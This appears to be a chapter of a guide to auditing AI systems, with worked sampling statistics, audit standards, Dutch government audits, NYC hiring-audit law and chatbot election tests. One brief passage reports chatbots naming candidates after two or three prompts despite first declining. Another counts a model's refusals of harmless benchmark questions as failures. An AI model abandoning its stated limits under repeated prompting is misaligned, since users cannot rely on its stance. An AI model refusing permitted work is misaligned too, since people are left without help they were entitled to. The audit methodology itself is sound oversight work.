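An organisation can usually produce a policy whether or not anybody followed it. So for each control the auditor needs a test that would come out differently if nobody had:

| Evidence | What the policy establishes | What shows that someone did it | A test that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI systems | Staff must register every AI tool | A dated list that matches the tools in use | Pick tools from invoices and expense claims, then look for them on the list |
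| Named owners | Every system has an owner | Decisions the owner made, with dates | Ask the owner what changed last, and compare the answer with the change log |
| Risk assessment | Someone assesses each system before launch and again later | An assessment that predates the launch, and measures that followed from it | Find something the organisation did differently because of the assessment |
| Data records | The system uses only suitable, permitted data | A record of sources, fields and checks | Compare one real input from October with the record |
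| Pre-release tests and approvals | A system must pass tests before release | Results, a pass mark set beforehand, and a signed approval | Find a release that a bad result stopped, delayed or changed |
| Change log | A manager approves every change | An approval dated before the change went live | Start from a change in the live system and look for its approval |
| Human-review records | A recruiter reviews every recommended rejection | Log entries for opening the application and deciding | Draw rejections at random and look for both entries |
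| Vendor terms | The vendor must announce model changes | The signed contract and the notices received | Take a change from the vendor's public release notes and look for the notice |
| Monitoring alerts | Somebody responds when a measure crosses a limit | Alerts with a time, a name and a response | Trigger a harmless alert and see who responds |
| Incident reports | Staff must report failures | Reports written at the time | Take an applicant's complaint and look for it in the incident file |
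| Proof of fixes | The organisation corrects failures by a set date | A new test carried out after the fix | Repeat whatever caused the original failure |

The inventory comes first because an auditor can't interview a tool's owner or check changes to the tool without knowing it exists. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. They reported 433 systems in past or present use, but only 5% of these appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register, so an auditor who started from the register would have missed nearly all of them. The true number may be higher, since the organisations could report only the systems they knew about.

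The same organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. The court also found that they had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, so an auditor shouldn't simply accept the ratings. The auditor could rate a few systems independently and ask about any large differences.

The employer did not train the language model, so it can't say what data the model was trained on, but it does know what data it sends to the vendor. If its data record states that the tool never receives applicants' names, the auditor can open one of October's inputs and check the CV for a name.

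#### Did the safety framework ever change a release?

The most informative evidence from a frontier developer may be a release that it handled differently because of its safety framework. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give possible examples in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They report that when recent models crossed thresholds for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, developers strengthened deployment and security protections, as their frameworks required.

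An auditor would want dates showing that the company wrote down the threshold before it ran the test and had the protections working before the release. If the company had already built the protections and would have shipped them without the framework, the case is weaker evidence that the framework constrained the company.

The absence of such a case is harder to interpret, because the framework may be new or no model may have come near a threshold. The auditor could then look for smaller evidence, such as a failed test that delayed a launch by a week, or minutes showing that a committee member objected and got an answer. If two years of releases contain nothing of the kind, the auditor can still describe how the framework would work, but has no evidence that it has ever constrained the company.

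#### Changes, vendors and silence

To find unapproved changes, the auditor has to start from the live system's configuration history and look for an approval for each change. Starting from the approvals would turn up only changes that had been approved. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the edition for organisations that use other companies' AI, asks auditors to check that change tickets for AI features include a security review, the business owner's sign-off and a plan for monitoring. The employer will probably have made few enough changes in six months for the auditor to check them all.

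Under the same edition, auditors should confirm that customers don't rely solely on their vendors' audits and have a process for reviewing vendor changes, such as a new model version. A report on the vendor can't show whether anyone at the employer noticed the model change in January.

An empty alert log could mean that nothing went wrong for six months or that the alert never worked, so it helps to trigger the alert deliberately. An empty incident file could likewise mean that there were no incidents or that nobody recorded them, and the second is more likely if the recruitment department has received many complaints.

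The Cloud Security Alliance's edition for model providers calls for new tests after a model is fixed, including adversarial tests where they apply. Its edition for customers allows some fixes to be deferred, in which case the auditor should look for a formal record that someone accepted the risk. That record can be good evidence if a manager with the authority to accept the risk signed it when the decision was made, but it is much weaker if the manager first wrote it months later.

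### Walking through one case

Before testing many items, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, which means following one item from beginning to end with the people who handle it. The employer's auditor might choose a rejection from October and go through it with the recruiter who handled it. The recruiter shows where the recommendation appeared, how they opened the application, where they recorded the decision and what triggered the rejection email. The auditor should choose the case, because the employer would naturally pick a tidy one.

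The walkthrough mainly tests design. The auditor can usefully ask what happens when a recruiter is ill, who can send a rejection without opening the application, and whether anyone ever does. Suppose the recruiter mentions a button that confirms 50 rejections at once. The button won't be in the policy, and the recruitment manager may not know that people use it. But the system then allows the failure that the review is meant to prevent, and the auditor should look separately at rejections confirmed in bulk.

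One successful case shows only that the control worked once. To have reasonable assurance that it worked throughout a six-month period, the auditor needs more cases and a way to decide how many.

### How many reviews to check

Suppose the tool recommended rejecting 20,000 of the 30,000 applications in the audit period. These 20,000 are the population. The auditor takes a random sample of them and checks whether a recruiter opened each application and recorded a decision before any rejection went out. If the records don't show this for an application, it is an exception.

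Let *p* be the true share of exceptions in the population and *n* the number of items drawn. Each item has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. (This treats the draws as independent, which is close enough when the population is much larger than the sample.)

An auditor who finds no exceptions in a sample of 59 reviews can state with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, the probability of drawing 59 clean reviews would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. With 58 it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the claim. For a rate below 10%, 29 clean reviews are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7%. As a rule of thumb, showing that the rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* clean reviews, so stronger claims need larger samples, such as 299 for a rate below 1%.

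"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 5% or more, the auditor would see 59 clean items less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this employer's rate is below 5%. That probability would also depend on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

#### What an exception does

If one of the 59 items is an exception, the auditor has to ask which values of *p* would make a result this good unlikely. The probability of finding at most one exception is

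(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 59*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁸

and it falls to 5% when *p* is about 7.8%. So a single exception raises the upper bound from just under 5% to about 7.8%. Further exceptions raise it again:

| Exceptions among 59 items | Upper bound on the exception rate | That share of 20,000 recommended rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.8% | about 1,560 |
| 2 | 10.3% | about 2,060 |
| 3 | 12.6% | about 2,520 |

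These are upper bounds, and the true numbers may be much lower. The employer claimed that a recruiter opened *every* application. One confirmed failure would refute that claim, but a sample of 59 with no failures can't prove it, because almost 1,000 applications could still have gone unopened.

The employer has electronic lists of rejections and of opened applications, so the auditor can match all 20,000 by computer and report the actual number of failures, with no confidence level needed for that step. Sampling is still useful for checking whether the log entries are accurate, and for controls where a person has to read each item, such as approvals in email threads.

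#### When a record is missing

Suppose that 58 of the 59 reviews are in order and the last has no log entry. The recruiter says they remember the application and may be right, but the item is still an exception because the employer can't show that the review took place. With one exception, the upper bound is 7.8%.

Leaving this item out or replacing it with another application would bias the sample, because records rarely go missing at random. A recruiter who skipped the review is more likely to have left no record of it than one who did it properly, so the auditor would be discarding the items most likely to be failures. With 58 clean items, the bound would still be only 5.03%, but it would not account for this bias.

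Other evidence from the time could still support the item, such as an email in which the recruiter discussed the application before the rejection went out. If there is none, the auditor should report that the employer could not provide evidence of a review, which is more accurate than reporting that no review happened. The missing record weakens the tracing claim more, because the employer said it could show the recruiter's decision for *any* rejection and can't do so for this one.

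#### Ways to misuse the rule

An employer with a decent control can easily fail a zero-exception test. If 1% of reviews are exceptions, a sample of 59 will contain at least one about 45% of the time. Auditors sometimes respond by enlarging the sample. One exception in 93 items would support a rate below 5% if the auditor had planned to draw 93 from the start. But if the auditor draws 59 and adds 34 only after finding an exception, a control with a true exception rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time, which is more than the 5% the test is meant to allow. The auditor should decide the rule for extending the sample before seeing any results.

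The arithmetic is also valid only if the auditor draws the 59 items at random from a complete list, so it doesn't apply if the employer picks them.

Random draws can miss short lapses too. If recruiters skipped every review for three days of the 181-day audit period, around 1.7% of reviews would be exceptions, and a sample of 59 would include none about 37% of the time. An auditor who learns from interviews that everybody was overwhelmed in the week before Christmas should draw extra items from that week and report them separately so they don't distort the estimate for the whole period.

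Checking every item is simpler when the population is small. If the screening tool changed nine times, the auditor can look at all nine approvals.

### SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2

SOC 2 reports are the most familiar example of the distinction between how controls are designed and how they operate. An accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria for security and, if the provider chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether, as of a single date, the provider has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often between three months and a year. It also lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions found.

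A company that introduced a control last week can get a Type 1 report on it, but has to wait for a Type 2 report. The employer's claims about review and change both need Type 2 evidence.

Suppose the vendor of the language model sends the employer's auditor a Type 2 report for the twelve months to 30 September. The report is good, but it covers only one month of the audit period. Vendors often cover such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed since the report's period ended. The accountant who wrote the report hasn't tested that statement.

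The auditor should also look for the vendor's list of what it expects customers to do, such as removing access for staff who leave. The accountant's conclusion partly depends on customers doing these things, and a customer can easily file the report without reading the list. The auditor should also check which systems the report covers, because even a genuine Type 2 report is no use in an AI audit if it covers only the company's billing system. The Cloud Security Alliance's edition for model providers tells auditors to confirm that training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure are in scope.

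Even when a SOC 2 report is relevant, its criteria don't cover most questions about AI, such as whether a model treats applicants fairly. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside assurance of frontier developers, including SOC 2 and ISO certifications, covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

They also note that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date faster than findings about who may approve a release. People discover new ways to attack a model and developers replace it, whereas companies change their governance less often. By their estimate, major frontier releases are roughly 110 days apart, so a six-month Type 2 period could cover two or more models but only one approval process. That suits a SOC 2 report reasonably well, provided nobody reads the report as an opinion on the models.

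### What Annex IV, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Cloud Security Alliance ask to see

An auditor can start from three existing lists of evidence, which overlap a good deal but were written for different purposes.

**Annex IV** of the EU AI Act sets out the technical documentation for a high-risk system. It starts with the system's intended purpose, its provider, how the version relates to earlier ones, and how the system interacts with other hardware and software. It also covers the development process, the data, the human-oversight measures, the risk-management system, changes over the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It requires test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. The signatures and dates are helpful because they are much harder to supply afterwards without lying.

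The EU has adopted the postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025, so providers have longer to prepare than the act originally gave them. The rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

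**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation. It requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of how systems could affect people, competent staff, internal audits, reviews by senior management and correction of problems. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects including data, the system's life cycle and suppliers. The organisation must state which controls it applies and justify leaving any out.

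The standard mostly lets the organisation set its own objectives, so a certificate doesn't guarantee any particular level of performance. The employer could hold one even if recruiters skipped 3% of reviews, as long as it had noticed the problem and was dealing with it through the process the standard requires.

**The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines** are instructions to the auditor, with separate editions for different roles. This suits AI because one company often builds the model and another decides how to use it. For some steps, the auditor only checks that an approved policy exists, which an organisation with a good writer could produce in a couple of days. Other steps require records, such as tickets and patch logs from recent incidents.

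| | Annex IV | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cloud Security Alliance guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One high-risk system | The organisation's management of AI | Individual controls, by role |
| Who holds the evidence | The system's provider | The organisation seeking certification | The model provider, the customer or another company in the chain |
| Evidence of design | System description, risk management, planned human oversight | Policy, responsibilities, chosen controls | Approved policies, contracts, assigned roles |
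| Evidence of operation | Signed test reports, record of changes | Internal audits, management reviews, corrections | Tickets, logs, samples of real work |
| Where the recruiters' reviews would appear | Only as a planned oversight measure | In operating records, if hiring is in scope | In the customer's records of how staff use AI tools |

The Cloud Security Alliance's edition for customers will help the employer's auditor most directly. A hiring system's Annex IV file could be complete and accurate without containing any recruiter's decisions. Neither document specifies how many reviews to check, nor does ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for "a representative sample" of models but gives no size. Annex IV and ISO/IEC 42001 set no acceptable exception rate, so the auditor and the employer have to agree on one, preferably before they know the result.

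### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework for judging government algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements.

#### How the court judged them

*Algoritmes getoetst*, the full report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), describes a framework that lists risks under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical questions are part of all four. For each risk, the court asked the organisation to explain what it had done and to provide supporting documents.

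At least two auditors then rated each control effective, partly effective or ineffective. The court showed its assessment to the organisation, accepted comments and further documents, and rated the controls again. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. A high remaining risk on any of the important elements was enough to fail.

The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. The court doesn't mention drawing a random sample of decisions when it describes its method. An "effective" rating is therefore closer to the result of a well-documented walkthrough than to finding no exceptions in a sample of 59 items.

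The court deliberately chose algorithms that affected many people or businesses and that it considered likely to have problems, so the results do not imply that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms were deficient. But it included only algorithms still in use, which excluded one of the worst. The benefits authority had used a model to select applications for manual checks from 2013 until July 2020, and stopped because it did not meet data-protection requirements. The Dutch data-protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

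#### What passed and what failed

The three systems that passed were technically simple. One is a decision tree that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and the other two exchange data between agencies. For example, the agency that collects traffic fines matches number plates to names and addresses from the vehicle registry. It had a written agreement with the registry on service quality, and evidence that it regularly monitored performance and disruptions. The court fairly concluded that responsible use is possible, but we can't tell from three simple systems how hard it would be to use a language model responsibly.

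The most common failure was in access control. Six organisations could not tell whether only the staff who needed access to the algorithm and its data had it, or who had the right to change the algorithm. For three of the six, weak IT controls were the main reason for failing. This wasn't really an AI problem, since the court had been reporting such weaknesses in government IT for years.

Outsourcing also caused problems. The National Office for Identity Data used an outside supplier's algorithm to check the quality of passport photographs. The contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office didn't know which characteristics it used and could not verify that it still worked. The office also could not have found out whether the algorithm rejected photographs of some groups more often than others.

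Most of the organisations did not check for bias and did not routinely have the expertise to do so. Many also took the absence of error messages as proof that an algorithm was working and did not compare its inputs with its outputs, so they might never notice if an application disappeared without causing an error.

#### Responses and later audits

Several organisations disputed the findings of *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), and the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The state secretary for digitalisation accepted the court's judgement and asked departments' own information and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs. The officers concluded that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being. They may have been right, but this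 meant relying on internal judgement of systems that had just failed an external audit.

The audit did have some lasting effects. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government promised its own framework for using algorithms, based partly on the material behind the court's criteria. The court also kept auditing algorithms and examines three in its yearly review of government, according to a letter to the lower house, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025).

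The Dutch police had failed in 2022 with a system for forecasting crime. A later audit, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026), examines a different police system, iTrechter, which searches data from number-plate cameras and other sensors for patterns that might indicate crime. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year.

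The remaining problems include failures of both design and operation. The form for requesting a profile didn't ask whether the police were allowed to use the data for that purpose, so officers could complete it correctly without checking. For some profiles, the police had not properly explained why they needed the data, although the procedure told them to. They had also never carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for such a system.

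For the profiles it examined, the court found that the police did not track what happened after iTrechter flagged a vehicle, so nobody could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many follow-ups had led to anything.

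## Evidence of what the system's outputs do

The employer may have turned away qualified people even if a recruiter opened every application that the tool recommended rejecting. For example, the tool might misread foreign qualifications, and the recruiters might usually accept its recommendations. The recruiters may never find out, because nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

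Evidence that a control was used doesn't show what outcome it produced. Before the 2026 US midterms, Anthropic tested how often its Claude models searched the web when asked about the elections. Two models did so on 92% and 95% of the questions, and the company concluded that users are "consistently routed to up-to-date information". These percentages measure the use of a control, web search, but not how many answers were right, because a chatbot can search and then misread what it finds.

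To measure an outcome, the auditor defines what counts as a failure, decides which outputs to draw from and takes a sample. The auditor then establishes the right answers without relying on the system, calculates the failure rate and its uncertainty, and compares the result with a limit both sides agreed on beforehand. The order matters because someone who has already seen the results can usually find a definition or a limit that suits them.

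### What counts as a failure, and among which outputs

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions in 2026 and reported failure rates from about 14% to 90%. The highest rate comes from a Forum AI study of four chatbots. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that 90% of the chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.

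The lowest figure comes from a test of seven chatbots, which McQue (2026) reported for NPR, the US public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The studies used different questions, so their rates aren't comparable, but even within this study, counting only errors that could mislead a voter cuts the rate by more than half.

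None of the employer's four claims is about accuracy. A tool that rejected two-thirds of applicants by lottery could satisfy them all. So suppose the auditor uses the right to add to the scope, and agrees with the employer that no more than 5% of recommended rejections should be wrong. They count a recommended rejection as wrong if the applicant met every requirement in the job advertisement that the tool was supposed to check. They use this narrow definition because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have done well in the job, which is what the employer cares about most.

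The choice of questions can change the failure rate just as much. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested each model on 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones per state. Failures on the adversarial questions can reveal a weakness, but they don't show how often ordinary voters get a bad answer.

Companies often object that testers' questions are not typical. In a test NPR ran alongside the seven-chatbot study, all five chatbots first declined to recommend a candidate, but four listed candidates to consider after two or three prompts. OpenAI replied that the experiment was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism of an earlier test, in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The objection is fair if someone presents the result as a rate for all users. The test still shows that the failure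 can happen, and an ordinary user might tell a chatbot that they are in a hurry, as NPR did.

Companies hold the data that could show how often people ask AI systems for voting advice. Anthropic told NPR that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week in September. An auditor with access to the logs could check such a figure.

For the employer, the population to sample is the 20,000 recommended rejections in the audit period. A sample of complaints would probably overstate the error rate, and a sample of people the employer hired would miss wrongful rejections.

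### Re-judging 400 rejections

The auditor draws 400 of these rejections at random and gives them to two experienced recruiters from outside the employer. The recruiters see the application and the job advertisement, but not the tool's recommendation, the employer's decision or each other's answers. A third recruiter settles disagreements. The auditor also mixes in some applications that the tool advanced, so that the recruiters can't assume every application was a rejection, and leaves these out of the calculation. The reviews take a lot of labour, which is one reason not to draw a much larger sample.

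Suppose they find that 12 of the 400 rejections were wrong. The estimated error rate is 12/400, or 3.0%. A common formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval, is

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 0.03 and *n* = 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Applied to all 20,000 recommended rejections, the estimate is 600 wrong ones, with a range of roughly 350 to 1,030.

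This result is close to the 5% limit. The upper end of the interval is above the limit, but the interval allows for error in both directions. A bound that allows only for underestimating the rate, like the one in the earlier calculation about recruiters' reviews, is about 4.8%, which is below the limit. Both methods are legitimate, so the auditor and the employer need to agree on the method as well as the limit before they see the result. A sample of 1,600 with the same error rate would give an interval of about 2.3% to 4.0%, which would put the rate below the limit by either method, but quadrupling the sample only halves the interval's width.

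The calculation also assumes that the outside recruiters judged correctly. Suppose the tool really made only four mistakes, a rate of 1%, but the recruiters wrongly marked 2% of the sound rejections as mistakes. They would report about 12 mistakes, eight of them false alarms. When mistakes are rare, even a low error rate among the recruiters can account for most of the mistakes they report, so the auditor should have someone else recheck all 12 and a random selection of the 388 rejections they judged sound.

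People make such errors even on simple tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, from tasks that are easy for people. Four people attempted the first question in each group of related questions, and 9% of their answers to questions kept in the final benchmark were wrong. A reviewer attributed all of these errors to the people rather than the questions.

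The researchers used another model to mark the AI models' answers, then had a model from a different company recheck the answers marked wrong. The second marker flagged about 3% of these as possibly right. That is reassuring, but this recheck can't find wrong answers that the first marker accepted.

### Showing that a failure is very rare

Some failures are too serious to tolerate at a rate of 3%. Suppose the tool could mix up two applicants' CVs, and the employer wants to claim that this happens less than once in 1,000 applications. By the rule for samples without exceptions, showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 tests without a mix-up (0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 5%).

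To test this, the auditor can put a different code in each of 3,000 invented applications, submit them, and have a computer check that each output contains the right code, so nobody needs to re-judge the applications. As with the recruiters' reviews, a test that allows no exceptions is harsh, because a tool that mixed up only one application in 2,000 would fail it about 78% of the time.

The 3,000 tests also have to differ in ways that matter. Submitting one application 3,000 times mostly shows that the tool can handle that application. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model, but to only 136 groups of closely related questions, so they calculated the uncertainty by group. Several models got at least one answer right in every group, but even that result only supports a success rate above 97.3%, well short of 999 in 1,000.

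### Comparing groups of applicants

The employer's claim about outcomes is based on the four-fifths rule. To test the claim, the auditor calculates the impact ratio by dividing the share of one group that advances by the share that advances in the most successful group. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the rule.

The tool recommends advancing a third of applicants overall, but the share varies by job. For warehouse jobs, it recommends advancing 960 of the 2,000 applicants in one racial group and 390 of the 1,000 in another. The selection rates are 48% and 39%, so the impact ratio is 0.39/0.48, or 0.81. This passes the 0.8 threshold, but it would have failed if the tool had recommended seven fewer people in the smaller group.

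To get an interval, the auditor can work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(0.61/390 + 0.52/960) ≈ 0.046

where 0.61 and 0.52 are the shares of each group that did not advance. Multiplying and dividing 0.81 by *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.046 gives an interval of about 0.74 to 0.89. Since 0.8 lies well inside it, the result is inconclusive about whether the tool would meet the four-fifths rule in the long run. Settling that at the same selection rates would take roughly 34 times as many applicants, or about 100,000. The employer receives 60,000 a year for all its jobs.

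The auditor counted everyone, so 0.81 is exact for these 3,000 people, and the employer can say that the ratio was above four-fifths. The interval matters to a reader who wants to know how the tool is likely to treat the next 3,000. It also lies entirely below 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two groups, a finding that a report saying only "passed" would leave out.

The auditor can't tell from the ratio why the gap exists. The groups may differ in relevant experience, or the tool may penalise something irrelevant that is more common in one group. Pooling different jobs can also create or hide a gap, for example if one group applies more often for jobs where few people advance. The employer didn't specify in its claim whether to pool jobs, and the two sides should have settled that in March.

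Applicants who didn't state their race also make the impact ratio uncertain. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculate how far a ratio could move if all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group. If 200 warehouse applicants left the question blank and all were in the smaller group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 390/1,200 to 590/1,200, depending on how many of the 200 were selected, and the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.02. That assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge about their own version, but only 6% of the data in this example is missing.

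### New York City's compulsory outcome audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a measurement like this from some employers. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, so an employer whose recruiters review every rejection could argue that its tool isn't covered.

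*The Rules of the City of New York* require auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a disparity at an employer that interviews only the top-scoring tenth of applicants.

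The rules don't require uncertainty intervals, even though a single selection can change a small group's impact ratio considerably. In the rules' own worked example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because this group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio but must still report its numbers and justify the exclusion. This avoids a misleading ratio, but the audit then provides very little information about the smallest groups.

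*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these audits "disparate impact audits" rather than "bias audits", the law's term, because they measure only one kind of bias, by race and gender. They don't cover age or disability. They also don't show whether the tool rejected qualified people or what recruiters did with its recommendations. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is very low.

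Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In 83%, race or sex data was missing for some applicants. Where an audit reported how many applicants had missing data, the researchers calculated the lowest possible ratios, and 70% could have been below 0.8. That share falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data resemble the others.

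Some of the data had little to do with hiring. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and about one in six audit reports relied on it. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

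The city has not done much to find such problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the responsible agency had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff re-judged cases that the agency had already looked at, much as the outside recruiters do for the employer. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. (These are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so the result isn't a failure rate of 17 in 32.)

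The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that in one call, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers complied.

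The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to investigate all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out Local Law 144 audits and would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

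### The system tested and the system people use

Even a careful test can measure the wrong system. In the chatbot test that NPR reported, the firm Dewey Square Group, working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, asked the chatbots voters' questions. Claude did worst, giving wrong or outdated information one time in three. Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the testing through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit said it had separately compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them comparable.

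Anthropic is right that the two set-ups differ, but its objection doesn't show how much the difference affected the answers. Comparing the set-ups directly is the right way to find out. The non-profit did so, but it described the comparison as internal, so readers can't check the result.

Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that before the 2024 election, Meta and Google also told testers that the consumer versions of their chatbots would better reflect their work on accuracy. The testers then tried some of the questions on those versions. ISD avoided this objection in its 2026 study by testing the default consumer models from the start.

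The employer's tool reaches the vendor's model through a developer interface, so testing the vendor's public chatbot would show little about how the tool treats applicants. The auditor should submit applications through the employer's careers page, with the same model version, instructions, rejection threshold and CV-reading software that the employer uses for real applicants. The test should include the CV-reading software because even a good model can reject a qualified applicant if the software drops the second page of the CV.

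Settings that look minor can change a system's scores substantially. Many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer, and more effort usually costs more. On the strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% at high effort to 63.1% at low effort. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, it fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. If the vendor advertises a score at high effort and the employer chose low effort to save money, the advertised score doesn't describe the system the employer uses.

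### Running the same test more than once

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run may not show how it usually behaves. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a related group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

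Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that succeeded 99% of the time, independently on each try, would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time, and one that succeeded 97% of the time would do so about 61% of the time. The real models did better than that because their failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

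An auditor needs to know whether the tool rejects the same qualified applicant every time or only on some runs. If the rejection is consistent, something in the application causes the error, and the auditor can look for other applications like it. An applicant who is rejected on two runs out of six is subject to luck. The auditor could run 200 real applications six times each, then repeat the runs after small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the education section or writing dates differently.

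The tool assesses each applicant once, so the single-try error rate is the right estimate of how many people it wrongly rejects, even though the consistency measure is stricter. Consistency matters more when the auditor wants to know whether two equally qualified applicants get the same treatment, or when the employer wants to rely on the tool for long chains of steps in which any failure spoils the result.

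### Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

The vendor will probably offer benchmark scores as evidence that its model is good. Even if the scores are accurate, the auditor has to ask whether the benchmark measures anything the employer needs.

An AI system's success at difficult work is weaker evidence than a person's that it can also do easy work in the same field. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models struggled with nearly opposite kinds of question. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models were especially weak at counting objects in pictures. A high score on graduate-level science questions therefore doesn't establish that a model can read a table of employment dates.

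Models can also do well on a test by remembering solutions. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of noticing the detail the researchers had changed. On the original puzzle, the same answer would have been correct and looked like reasoning. The researchers published only about a fifth of the questions to keep future models from memorizing the benchmark.

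*Humanity's First Exam* includes only questions that at least one of the models the researchers tried got wrong, so its failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday easy questions. Errors in perceiving images, mostly about positions and counts, caused 73% of the wrong answers. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to a tool that receives CVs as text, though it is more relevant if applicants upload scans.

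The score depends on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some questions, and its strictest score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if the researchers didn't count refusals and other missing answers as failures. They count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. The employer should do the same if a refusal means nobody considers the application.

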